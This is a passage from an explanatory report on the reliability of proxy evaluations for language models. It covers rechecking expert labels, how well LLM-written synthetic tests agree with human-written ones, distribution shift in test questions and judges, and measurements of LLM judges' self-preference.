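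Legal questions are harder to divide into settled and open ones. Whether a court has overturned a precedent is a matter of fact, but how far the precedent extends to a new case may remain open until another court decides. A benchmark that accepted only one answer to an open question would count legitimate disagreement as error.

### Rechecking disagreements without favouring the model

Evaluators who suspect errors in the expert labels often recheck only the items on which the judge and the expert disagree. With yes-or-no labels, this can only raise the judge's score, because every correction changes the expert's label to match the judge's. In the table above, the judge and the expert disagree on 30 items, and a careful review would find that the expert was wrong on 10 of them. Correcting those 10 labels would raise the judge's score from 97% to 98%, even further above its true accuracy of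 94%. The review would miss the 40 items that both got wrong.

Reviewers can correct this by also rechecking a random sample of the agreements. If they examined 200 of the 970, they would expect to find about 8 shared mistakes. That scales to about 40 across all 970, which lowers the estimate of the judge's accuracy to about 94%. A sample of 200 gives only a rough estimate, but it would be enough to show that the score of 98% was too high.

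Chandra and colleagues describe rechecking Astra's apparent failures, but not the answers that matched the key. The risk that a matching answer and the key are both wrong is smaller with their numerical answers than with yes-or-no labels. Two wrong yes-or-no labels always match, but two people or programs are unlikely to reach the same wrong number unless they make the same mistake.

To compare several systems, the reviewers should recheck the same items for all of them. They can draw these at random, or take every item that any system failed plus a sample of those that all systems passed. Choosing items because one system failed them gives that system an advantage, as may have happened with GPT-5.6-Sol.

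Reviewers also shouldn't know which verdict came from the model. The expert who reviewed machine labels for Brazilian court decisions agreed with every one, which shows how easily people accept a verdict they see first. Reviewers should see both verdicts in random order and in the same format, because a long explanation would reveal which one is the model's and might also persuade by its length. Ideally, the reviewers didn't write the original labels, and at least two of them decide separately before discussing their decisions.

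When an expert and a model disagree, evaluators need more options than ruling for one or the other. If both answers are defensible, both should get credit. If the question is faulty, the evaluators should repair it or drop it for every system. Writing down in advance what counts as defensible helps prevent anyone from stretching the definition after seeing which system would benefit.

Any change to the answer key has to apply to every system, including ones nobody has tested yet. In TheoPhysEval, two problems did not fully specify their conventions, and Chandra and colleagues widened the key to accept the conventions that appeared in the answers. A later system that uses another valid convention could still lose the point. Stating the convention in the question and then running every system again would avoid that.

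## Do tests written by language models rank systems as human-written tests do?

A developer who has documents but no questions, such as a firm with its own product manuals, can have a language model write a whole test. To check such a test, researchers run the same systems on it and on a human-written test of similar material, then compare the two rankings. The rankings have mostly matched well on multiple-choice questions of fact when the systems differed widely in ability. The match is much less dependable for open-ended answers or for systems of similar quality.

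### From a document to a test

Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, describe a pipeline that needs only a document, such as a textbook, and a language model:

1. A program converts the document to plain text and splits it at the author's section breaks, so that the questions will come from every part of it.
2. The model reads one section and lists the topics that an exam for experts should cover.
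3. For each topic, the model rereads the section and writes one hard question, the correct answer and a justification. For a multiple-choice test it also writes three wrong options. The justification doesn't appear in the test. It is there to make the model less likely to supply a wrong answer.
4. Another model scores each question from 1 to 10 on how clear it is, how well the section supports it, whether the answer is correct and whether the justification holds up.

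For example, Llama 3.3 70B used a paragraph about French campaigns in North America to write a question about the year in which French ships successfully defended the fortress of Louisbourg. The options were the years 1755 to 1758, and the model gave 1757 as the answer.

The model that writes the question has the passage, while the systems under test must answer from memory. It can therefore write a sound question that it couldn't have answered without the passage. A judge with no reference answer lacks this advantage, and Krumdick and colleagues found such a judge unreliable on questions it can't solve.

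The scores in step 4 help to identify models that write poor questions, but they are themselves machine labels. Majurski and Matuszek therefore checked by hand 120 questions that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had written from textbooks, 20 in each of six subjects. They judged 111 of the question-answer pairs fully correct and 104 fully supported by the textbook. The share of pairs that were not fully correct was 7.5%, but with a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 4% or as high as 14%.

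Some of the faulty questions referred to "the descriptions provided", which a system taking the test can't see. One mathematics question asked for an equation with a certain property, but the answer key gave only one of many possible answers. The reviewers were sometimes lenient. One question stated that Germany got 2.4% of its electricity from renewable sources in 2020, when the real share was over 40%. The reviewers attributed this to an incomplete table in the textbook and passed the question because the answer followed from the table.

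Errors at this rate don't necessarily change a ranking, because good systems usually all lose the same point on a faulty question. But they lower the highest score a good system can reach.

### Results by question writer and format

To compare rankings, Majurski and Matuszek took 12 existing collections of human-written questions about short passages and drew 100 passages from each. Thirteen models wrote new questions about the same passages, then answered both sets. Llama 4 Maverick had reworded the human-written questions to make sense without the passage and had written most of the wrong options, so that set was not entirely human-written.

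The table gives results for some of the question writers. The "ensemble" test mixes questions from five models. The ranking columns show the Spearman correlation between the systems' average results on the two tests. The score columns show the Pearson correlation between their accuracies on each collection separately.

| Question writer | Ranking, multiple choice | Ranking, open-ended | Scores, multiple choice | Scores, open-ended |
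|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.73 |

The multiple-choice test written by GPT-4.1 mini was so easy that every system scored close to 100%, probably because its long questions revealed too much about the answers. Its scores therefore correlated only weakly with accuracy on the human-written test. The rank correlation was higher, at 0.75, because it ignores the size of the gaps between systems. A developer could detect this failure without expert labels by checking whether nearly all systems score close to 100%.

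The reason for the lower result on open-ended questions is less clear. Majurski and Matuszek write that none of their findings depend on the format, but the ensemble's 0.61 on open-ended questions is hard to reconcile with that. On six of the 12 collections, the ensemble reached 0.97 for multiple-choice questions and 0.92 for open-ended ones, so the lower figure depends on which collections are averaged. The 0.61 is also imprecise, since with 13 systems a rough 95% interval around it runs from about 0.1 to 0.9.

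Open-ended synthetic tests can produce similar rankings without matching the rankings from human-written tests. Two such tests, one made from a review of robotic hands and the other from a survey of benchmark methods, ranked the systems almost identically (correlation 0.97). Both placed two mid-sized Gemma models above all the others, including GPT-4.1. Neither document had a human-written test against which to check that result.

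In a more demanding trial, Majurski and Matuszek imitated six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of difficult exam-style questions. They used free textbooks that didn't necessarily cover the same topics as the original questions, but the ranking correlation was still 0.83. That is a good result for such a loose match, though the systems ranged from a model with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach.

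### Choosing a model for one subject

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourrier and colleagues, 2025) reports both an even better match and a much worse one from the same experiment. Its pipeline resembles the one above but adds two automatic filters. The model must quote the passage that supports each answer, and a program discards questions whose quotations don't match the source. Another program groups near-identical questions and keeps one from each group. Twenty trained annotators checked about 2,000 questions from 26 models and found about 85% clear, sensible and answerable from the source.

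Shashidhar and colleagues used Wikipedia pages to imitate seven subjects from MMLU, an older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro, for less than $15 in total. Eight models took both versions. The two versions ranked the models identically by average score over the seven subjects. Across all 56 individual scores, one for each model in each subject, the Spearman correlation between the two versions was only 0.30.

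The low figure seems to say that the test is useless within a single subject, but it mostly reflects something else. Some subjects became harder in the synthetic version and others became easier, as the accuracies of three of the models show:

| Model | Social science, human-written | Social science, synthetic | Virology, human-written | Virology, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 91% | 52% | 56% | 65% |
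| Llama 3 8B | 85% | 49% | 55% | 59% |
| Llama 2 7B | 58% | 34% | 42% | 38% |

Within each subject, both versions rank these three models in the same order. Pooling the subjects weakens the correlation, because a score of 85% in social science on one version corresponds to 49% on the other, while 56% in virology corresponds to 65%. This doesn't matter for choosing a model, which only requires comparing models on the same subject.

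To judge a synthetic test of a single subject, we need the correlation across the eight models in that subject. The published scores give 0.81 in astronomy, 0.88 in social science, 0.92 in virology and 0.93 in world religions. These correlations are high, but a synthetic test can still miss a large difference between two models. In astronomy, Llama 3 8B and the much larger Llama 3 70B each got 72% of the synthetic questions right, so a developer would sensibly have picked the smaller model, which is cheaper to run. On the human-written questions, the smaller model scored 72% and the larger one 91%. The synthetic astronomy test had only about 70 questions, so chance may explain part of this discrepancy.

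The perfect agreement between the rankings by average score was also partly luck. Two pairs of models were less than half a point apart on the synthetic test, and each average had a margin of error of about two points. If both pairs had come out in the opposite order, Kendall's tau would have been 0.86 instead of 1.

### Retrieval settings and answer-writing models

Developers often have to choose between versions of one product rather than between unrelated models. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) tested whether synthetic questions can guide that choice for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which write answers from retrieved passages.

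The study used four collections, each with 94 to 100 human-written questions. Two were public sets of questions about Wikipedia articles. The other two came from the software company Pega and contained questions that users had asked its assistants. GPT-4o wrote another 100 questions for each collection from a sample of that collection's documents, with a simple prompt and no filtering.

In the retrieval experiment, GPT-4o mini wrote all the answers and only the search settings changed. A system could retrieve one passage, up to five, up to ten, or ten however poorly they matched the question. In the other experiment, the search settings stayed the same and five models wrote the answers: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a 7-billion-parameter Llama, which was missing from one of the Pega collections.

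The retrieval settings ranked in much the same order on the synthetic questions as on the human-written ones. Averaged over the four collections, Kendall's tau was 0.84 when the researchers scored answers with BLEU, which counts short runs of words shared with a reference answer, and 0.67 when they used a measure of similarity in meaning. The exception was a score for how highly the search placed the useful passages, for which tau was only 0.08. Synthetic questions usually needed only one passage, while human-written questions often needed more.

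For the five answer-writing models, however, agreement between the two rankings varied widely with the collection and the score. Tau was sometimes negative, which means the order was closer to reversed than to correct.

Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the synthetic questions were too simple and specific. One human-written question asks how many state parks Virginia has, and the answer depends on the year. One of GPT-4o's questions asks which award the actor Ethan Peck won at a particular film festival. A vague question has many good answers, and models with different styles will answer it differently. This would matter less in the retrieval experiment, where one model wrote all the answers. The researchers also suspect that GPT-4o's questions and reference answers favoured its own style. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rankings also differed on scores that don't use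 a reference answer.

These causes are plausible, but four systems are too few to establish them. They make only six pairs, so a tau of 0.84 over four collections means that about two of the 24 pairs were in the wrong order. Random orders would rarely do that well. However, systems that retrieved more text generally did better, and almost any reasonable test would show that retrieving one passage is not enough.

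The failure with answer-writing models is just as uncertain. Suppose one model answers 70% of questions correctly in the long run and another answers 75%. On a test of 100 questions, the worse model will score higher about one time in five, so two human-written tests of that length would disagree about the order roughly a third of the time. Van Elburg and colleagues had no second human-written test to compare with, so some of the disagreement may have nothing to do with who wrote the questions. A model also drafted the Pega reference answers, which experts then checked and edited, so those answers may have favoured models that write like that one.

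A synthetic test therefore gives a team little evidence for switching its answer-writing model, even if the researchers' explanation is wrong.

### The same test can look good or bad

A 2024 study by Maheshwari and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the task and the score. Besides the flight enquiries, they had language models imitate tests of sorting requests into seven purposes, rating how similar two headlines or tweets are, and finding names in text. The researchers ranked six systems on each.

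For the seven purposes, the synthetic tests closely reproduced both the ranking and the scores. For names in political text, the result depended on how the researchers marked the answers. They averaged each system's results over synthetic tests by six models and compared the ranking with the real one. With the same texts and systems each time, the Spearman correlation was 0.94 when they marked whether a system had identified the type of name, 0.71 when the system also had to mark exactly where each name began and ended, and 0.20 when they gave credit for partial overlaps.

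Maheshwari and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the difficulty of the task, since a system must find several names in one text instead of giving a single answer. They may be right, but six systems are too few to be sure, because ranking the systems at random would produce a correlation of at least 0.6 about one time in eight.

### Tests without source documents

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Benchmarking*, ranked more systems and used no documents. Their method needs two prompts, one for writing the questions and one for grading the answers. The writing prompt has blanks for details such as the topic, difficulty, style and writer's background, which a program fills at random from millions of possible combinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 requests to chatbots in each of four languages, then graded the replies on a six-point scale.

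The researchers compared the resulting rankings with votes by Chatbot Arena visitors. They also had the same judge grade replies to those visitors' real requests, which were machine-translated for languages other than English. Since the judge was the same, the difference between the last two columns comes from the questions.

| Language | Pairs of chatbots | Pairs in the wrong order, synthetic requests | Pairs in the wrong order, real requests |
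|---|---|---|---|
| English | 231 | 33 | 22 |
| Chinese | 231 | 38 | 23 |
| French | 66 | 10 | 11 |
| Korean | 78 | 12 | 6 |

In English, replacing real requests with synthetic ones increased by half the number of system pairs ranked in the wrong order. The real requests had an advantage because they came from the same website as the votes. In all four languages, the synthetic test, which cost about $5 to write, still matched the votes better than the average of several standard benchmarks.

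The translation results are better evidence of agreement with experts, because professional translators supplied the human ranking. Pombal and colleagues tested up to seven translation systems in each of 11 language pairs. The synthetic test put 30 of 143 pairs of systems, about a fifth, in the wrong order. Established automatic scores, applied to texts that professionals had chosen and translated, put 24 to 27 in the wrong order. The synthetic test therefore made slightly more errors, but it needs no professional translators.

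### Testing the scoring methods with damaged text

Developers also have to decide which automatic score to trust, such as BLEU or a score that compares meanings. They normally check which one agrees best with human ratings. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) replace those ratings with text that a language model has deliberately damaged.

A language model rewrites a good reference text at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase at level 0 to severe fabrication at level 5. A good scoring method should give lower scores as the damage increases. The researchers ranked scoring methods by how closely their scores followed the damage levels, then compared this ranking with one based on agreement with human ratings.

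On questions about local knowledge in Czech and Slovak, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.77 to 0.96, depending on the model and prompt. For translation from English, it was only 0.28 to 0.49 into Czech and 0.27 to 0.51 into Icelandic. For summaries, it ranged from 0.04 with one model to 0.83 with another. For translation from Czech into Ukrainian, it was 0.79 to 0.95, partly because one family of scores discards Cyrillic letters. Those scores failed on Ukrainian under both rankings, which made the order easier to reproduce.

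Eigler and colleagues suggest that English–Czech translation systems are hard to rank because they are all good. They expected ranking to be easier in languages such as Icelandic, where output is more varied, but the Icelandic results were about as weak. Another possible reason is that severe inventions are easier to detect than the small errors good systems make, so a method may pass the damage test and still miss the errors that distinguish real systems.

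A synthetic test may agree weakly with a human-rated benchmark because the human-rated benchmark is poor. Liu, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings*, studied tests of text simplification, where a system rewrites a difficult sentence in plain language. The reliability of a single rater was 0.23 on one existing benchmark and 0.67 on the researchers' own test, for which a model had written most of the difficult sentences. Its ratings also favoured larger models, as the researchers expected. However, this check covered only 20 sentences and four models from one family. The raters also had clearer instructions, which may explain part of the improvement.

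### When the rankings agreed

It mattered a great deal which model wrote the questions, but a model's general ability was a poor guide to how good its test would be. In Majurski and Matuszek's experiments, the smallest model wrote a multiple-choice test with a ranking correlation of 0.25, yet GPT-4.1 (0.80) did worse than Llama 3.1 8B (0.89). Llama 4 Maverick did best, which nobody could have known beforehand. Mixing questions from several capable models worked nearly as well and avoided having to guess which model would be best. Maheshwari and colleagues also recommend averaging over several question writers.

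Making the test requests more varied improved the ranking more than adding requests did. In the English chatbot test by Pombal and colleagues, going from 100 to 500 requests raised the share of correctly ordered pairs of chatbots by only about 2.5 percentage points, while specifying more than the topic in the prompt used to write the requests could add over 6. These results come from 22 chatbots of widely differing quality and may not hold for close versions of one product.

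Agreement was also better where the synthetic questions had the same form as the real ones. In the retrieval experiment, van Elburg and colleagues found the closest match on the two collections where synthetic and human-written questions and answers were most similar in length. Developers can check whether their synthetic questions have the right form by comparing them with a few dozen user questions, even if no expert has answered those.

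The most consistent condition for agreement between the rankings was a wide spread of ability among the systems. Majurski and Matuszek say that their method is not yet suitable for measuring the strongest models. A synthetic test is therefore a reasonable way to cut a list of 15 candidates to three, but the developer should make the final choice with real questions.

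## What goes wrong when the proxy's items differ from the real ones?

A synthetic test can favour the wrong system, even if every question is sound and every answer correct, because its questions differ from those the system will face in use. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or check a proxy and the data people apply it to.

Suppose half of all real questions are easy and half are hard. System A answers 96% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, while system B answers 94% and 50%. On real questions, A scores 63% and B scores 72%. If a language model writes a test in which 95% of the questions are easy and every label is correct, A scores 92.7% and B scores 91.8%, so A ranks above B despite being worse on real questions.

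In general, a score is a weighted average,

score = w1·s1 + w2·s2 + …

where each s is the system's accuracy on one kind of question and each w is the share of the test made up of that kind. A developer who knows the real shares can correct the weights. That won't help if the synthetic questions of some kind are easier than real questions of the same kind, because then the accuracies are wrong too.

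### Valid questions that are too easy

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write imitations of two human-written reading tests based on Wikipedia passages. DROP tests reasoning about quantities, and CondaQA tests whether a system understands what a negative statement implies. In one CondaQA passage, a man loses nearly everything he owns in a fire but still has a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could play the guitar afterwards. In an edited version, he loses the guitar too, which changes the answer.

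The instructions for the original crowdworkers made poor prompts, so the researchers wrote new ones over several rounds. In the final method, GPT-4 Turbo wrote eight questions for each passage, then filtered them in further calls. About 73% of the resulting CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions were valid under the original guidelines. To compare difficulty, the researchers kept only questions that one of them had judged valid and that at least two of three annotators answered the same way.

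The table shows five models' scores. CondaQA scores are the percentage of correct answers, and DROP scores measure word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, synthetic | DROP, human-written | DROP, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
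| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

On CondaQA, GPT-4o went from last place to first, and six of the ten pairs of systems changed order. On DROP, scores rose by 17 to 24 points, but the order stayed the same.

Both results are weaker than they look. The synthetic CondaQA test had only 59 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 5 points. All five systems scored within 8 points of one another, so chance could have changed their order. The DROP gap may come mostly from the human-written sample, which was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on it but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the full DROP test, close to its 84.8 on the synthetic version. CondaQA's human-written sample was not unusually hard, so CondaQA is better evidence that synthetic questions are easier. Its gap ranged from almost nothing for Llama to 14 points for GPT-4o.

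Although the synthetic version was easier by some measures, Llama did worse on it when Gill and colleagues gave credit only if a system answered a question correctly for the original passage and all its edited versions. Llama scored 36% on the synthetic test, compared with 51% on the human-written one.

### Why validity checks miss the difference

A validity check tests whether each item, taken individually, follows the guidelines. CondaQA's guidelines require a question about something the negative statement implies, and a simple question can meet that requirement as well as a subtle one. Difficulty depends on the systems as well as the question, so a reviewer can't reliably judge it without running the systems.

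Reviewers may prefer simpler items. Gill and colleagues asked 16 language-technology researchers to compare human-written and synthetic items without telling them which was which. In five of six categories, the researchers picked the synthetic item more often, though mostly by small margins. Gill and colleagues think this is because the synthetic items were simpler and followed the guidelines more closely, whereas the crowdworkers each interpreted the guidelines a little differently and added touches of their own. That variety may have helped make the human-written test hard.

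Filtering could make the problem worse, since an unusual question is more likely to fail a filter. The researchers suspect that their step-by-step prompts made the questions more valid but less difficult.

A developer could keep revising the prompts until systems score as low on the synthetic test as on a human-written one, but each round would need new human answers (the researchers paid $1,744 for 1,242), and the developer would need a human-written test to set the target score. Gill and colleagues also warn that questions written to defeat current models tend to be unnatural.

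### SHELF, a synthetic library

A much larger comparison comes from library cataloguing. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) presents 62,899 documents written by 25 language models, with the subject, genre and audience of each specified in advance. The main task is to assign each document to one of 21 broad subject classes used by the Library of Congress.

Bommarito compared these documents with two human-written collections: 3,016 passages from the free online library Project Gutenberg and 4,924 English catalogue records from Tang's LCSHBench. Bommarito trained a simple classifier, which counts words and gives rarer ones more weight, on part of each collection and then tested it on all three. The scores run from 0 to 1 and weight every subject class equally.

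| Classifier trained on | Tested on SHELF | Tested on book passages | Tested on catalogue records |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Book passages | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Catalogue records | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

A library that trained this classifier on SHELF would see a score of 0.88 there but only 0.32 on real books. A classifier trained on real book passages reached only 0.51 on other real passages. So about two-thirds of the fall from 0.88 to 0.32 comes from real books being harder to classify, and the rest comes from training on SHELF instead of real passages.

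The size of the collections doesn't explain the difference. When Bommarito cut all three to 3,016 documents, the classifier trained on SHELF scored 0.81 on SHELF and 0.23 on the book passages. Document length doesn't explain it either, since SHELF remained by far the easiest collection when every document was cut to its first 200 words.

The lowest score in the table, 0.21, came from a classifier trained on human-written book passages and tested on human-written catalogue records, so machine authorship can't be the only cause of low scores. Bommarito points out that the two collections differ in form and in cataloguing practice. A developer who borrows a human-written benchmark can have the same problem.

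The ranking of systems changed much less than their scores did. On each collection, Bommarito separately ranked 24 embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that other programs can compare.

| Rankings compared | Spearman correlation | 95% interval | Pairs in a different order, out of 276 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF and book passages | 0.87 | 0.61 to 0.98 | 33 |
| SHELF and catalogue records | 0.77 | 0.43 to 0.96 | 49 |
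| Book passages and catalogue records | 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.99 | 22 |

The intervals, which come from resampling the models, are wide enough that the true agreement could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent. They also overlap, so the data don't establish that SHELF agrees less with the two human-written collections than they agree with each other.

Some of the agreement comes from models that are easy to rank. Without the three weakest models, the correlation with the catalogue records fell to 0.66, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.93. The best 12 scores on SHELF were within 0.05 of each other, so it too is better for ruling out poor models than for choosing among good ones.

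### Items that give away their label

A document written to fit a given label may contain the label's words, and a system can then find the right class by matching words. The name of the subject class appeared in the first 200 words of 19.1% of SHELF documents and 6.1% of the book passages. The book passages provide a baseline, because a real book about music will often contain the word "music" too.

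In SHELF, much of this leakage came from the prompts. They gave the models a description of each genre, such as "spatial representations, geographic visualizations" for maps, but used the exact label words for topics. In the newer part of the collection, 45% of documents repeated a topic label within their first 200 words, while only 1.4% repeated the genre label.

To measure the effect, Bommarito deleted the label words from every document, including plurals and the longer words within a label, and retested 21 models. Because shortening a document might lower scores by itself, as a control he also tested versions with the same number of random words deleted from each document.

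| Collection | Full text | Label words deleted | Random words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.797 |
| Book passages | 0.432 | 0.420 | 0.433 |
| Catalogue records | 0.525 | 0.501 | 0.526 |

Removing the label words lowered the models' scores by 3.4 points on SHELF and 1.2 points on the book passages, while removing random words made almost no difference. The models' ranking hardly changed, and the rankings before and after the removal had a correlation of 0.987. Nearly all the models seem to have gained about equally from the leaked label words.

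The leak also explains little of the difference in difficulty. The models scored about 37 points higher on SHELF than on the book passages before the deletion, and 34 points higher afterwards. The deletion can't remove subtler clues, though. A document written on request about music may mention orchestras, composers and concerts in its first paragraph, while a page from the middle of a real book on music may mention none of them.

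Leakage of label terms is hard to prevent. When Bommarito told the models not to use the topic words as labels, the share of documents containing them fell from 82% to 4% for one model and from 62% to 23% for another. But coverage of the assigned topics also fell by about 12 percentage points, according to a judge that didn't know which prompt had produced each document. A more discursive style, meant to reduce leakage, instead raised exact copying of label terms from 29% to 36%.

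### Questions that users do not ask

A model that writes questions from a set of documents tends to cover all of them, though real users mostly need only a few. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) studied a chatbot for students at a faculty of the Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed answered.

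Class schedules accounted for 27% of the students' questions and 8% of the synthetic ones. The academic calendar accounted for 7.5% of the students' questions and none of the synthetic ones, while internships and theses came up four to five times as often in the synthetic set. Almost half of the students' questions couldn't be answered from any single page, because they needed live or personal information or were too vague. Every synthetic question had an answer in the documents, so the synthetic test couldn't show whether the chatbot would reply that it had no answer when the documents didn't contain one.

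The researchers compared three search methods on the synthetic questions and on the 165 student questions that had a matching page. The table shows how often each method returned the right page among its first five results.

| Search method | Synthetic questions | Student questions | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| By meaning, ChromaDB software | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| By meaning, Qdrant software | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
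| By meaning and keywords, Qdrant software | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

Keyword matching helped with the synthetic questions, which averaged 16 words, but not with the students' questions, which averaged 7. Kucia and Gawlik say the ranking was inverted, which slightly overstates the result, since 54.5% and 52.7% differ by only three questions. Even so, a developer relying on the synthetic test would have chosen a method eight times slower than the fastest one for no visible benefit.

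Weighting the synthetic questions by real demand would not have fully corrected the scores. In six of the seven largest topics common to both sets, search also did worse on the students' questions than on synthetic questions about the same topic. The student sample is also imperfect, because people filling in a survey may write shorter questions than they would type into a chatbot. A system that ignored the question and always returned the five most popular pages would have scored 54.5% on the student sample, matching the best real search method.

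### A judge used on unfamiliar answers

Distribution shift affects judges too, when they grade answers unlike those on which experts checked them.

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 handwritten exam solutions by secondary-school students to 14 mathematics problems. Language models told to act as students wrote another 224 solutions to the same problems. Human experts marked both sets, and four judges then marked them using a reference solution and a marking scheme.

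Gemini 3 Pro matched the experts' mark exactly on 67.6% of the model-written solutions but only 37.7% of the students' solutions. It was off by two or more points on 12.8% of the model-written solutions and 28.7% of the students'. The other three judges also did worse on the students' solutions. On a sample of 50 student solutions, a second human marker gave the same mark as the first 82% of the time, so unclear marking rules can't explain most of the judges' errors. A school that tested Gemini 3 Pro only on model-written solutions would have expected nearly twice the accuracy it got on students' solutions.

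Mao and colleagues found that the models' mistakes clustered more tightly than the students' mistakes and were easier for a language model to predict. The researchers also took 72 student solutions that Gemini had badly misjudged and rewrote them in a standard style. Gemini still misjudged 89% of them by two points or more, so untidy writing was not the main problem. The study used only 14 problems, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other subjects, but its direction was the same for all four judges.

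A judge can also become less accurate as the systems it grades improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair written by the same model. On competition mathematics, every judge trained on answers from older, weaker models was less accurate on answers from newer, stronger ones. Retraining on newer answers helped by up to 7.6 percentage points, and the retrained judges did about as well on the old answers as before. The judges were small models trained for this task, so the result may not apply to a general model that is only given instructions.

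The likely reason applies more widely, since a stronger system's wrong answers may be harder to recognise. A judge that misses more of a new version's mistakes can then score that version higher even if it has not improved.

Replacing the judge causes another kind of shift. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient, contrary to the common assumption that newer judges are stricter, and the evidence that the newer Gemma was stricter was only suggestive. With Mistral, 93% of the scores were a single value, yet 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed between versions. Because so many proposals were tied, tiny changes in the scores could decide which ones were selected.

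### Detecting shift before trusting a proxy

Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 questions from the intended users and comparing them with the synthetic ones by topic, length, which documents they concern and whether those documents can answer them. In Warsaw, 50 questions would have been more than enough to show that one topic was underrepresented in the synthetic set. Its true share was 27%, which has a standard error of about 6 points in a sample that size, and its share of the synthetic set was 8%.

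To check vocabulary, a developer can count how often synthetic items contain the words of their own label, then do the same for real items cut to the same length. If the synthetic items contain them much more often, Bommarito's deletion test shows whether the difference matters, provided it includes the random-word control. Both steps are automatic.

Checking difficulty takes more work because experts have to answer the real questions. The developer should run several systems on both the synthetic test and a set of real questions with expert answers, since the gap between the two scores can be large for one system and absent for another, as it was for GPT-4o and Llama. With 100 real questions, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is small enough to detect a synthetic test that is 20 points too easy but too large to detect a 5-point difference.

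A sample of real requests can also become outdated. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that the requests people send to language models differ more and more from earlier ones over time, so a sample from a product's first month may poorly represent what its users ask a year later.

A judge needs to be checked again against expert labels on each new generation of systems. Pooling the new answers with older ones could hide a decline in the judge's agreement with experts. The sample also has to include work by people if the judge will grade such work.

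*Who Drifted* (2026) addresses the problem of telling whether a change in scores comes from the system or the judge. A simple safeguard is to keep a fixed set of old answers and have the current judge rescore them periodically. Because the answers stay the same, any shift in their scores beyond the judge's usual random variation must come from the judge. Zhang and Yang propose a similar check, of about 200 judge calls, before a new version of the judge scores anything important. The developer should compare the items each version would select as well as the average scores, because most of the selection can change while the average barely moves.

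## When does a proxy favour systems that resemble or contain its own model?

A proxy with realistic questions can still be unfair if the language model behind it is connected to one of the systems under test. This circularity can arise in three ways. A judge may grade its own answers or those of a related model. A developer may have trained the system on text from the model that wrote or grades the test. The system may contain the judge, or its developer may have tuned it to the judge's scores. Any of these can make the judge more lenient towards one system than another, which can rank the worse system first.

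### Does a judge prefer its own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs, or those of related models, higher than their quality warrants. Zheng and colleagues listed it among the biases of judges in 2023. Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge that picks its own answer in 70% of comparisons may have written the better answer in 70% of them.

An answer key helps separate the two explanations. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 questions, and its own answer is better on 60 of them. It picks its own answer on 54 of those 60, but also on 16 of the 40 where its own answer is worse. In total it picks its own answer 70 times, 10 more than the number of questions on which that answer is better. Researchers usually focus on the 16 incorrect picks, which are 40% of the questions where the judge's answer is worse.

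Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this figure is misleading. The judge probably did badly on those 40 questions because they were hard for it, and if it can't tell which answer is right, it may vote almost at random. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison, replacing the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from a different model. If the judge votes for its own bad answers 40% of the time and for other models' bad answers 36% of the time, its self-preference is 4 percentage points.

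They applied this control to the designs of four earlier studies, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, it removed about 90% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the tests no longer showed a statistically significant effect. The largest correction was for news summaries, which a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues had used to link self-preference to models' ability to recognise their own writing. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own worse summaries about half the time, the rate expected from guessing, and chose other models' worse summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often.

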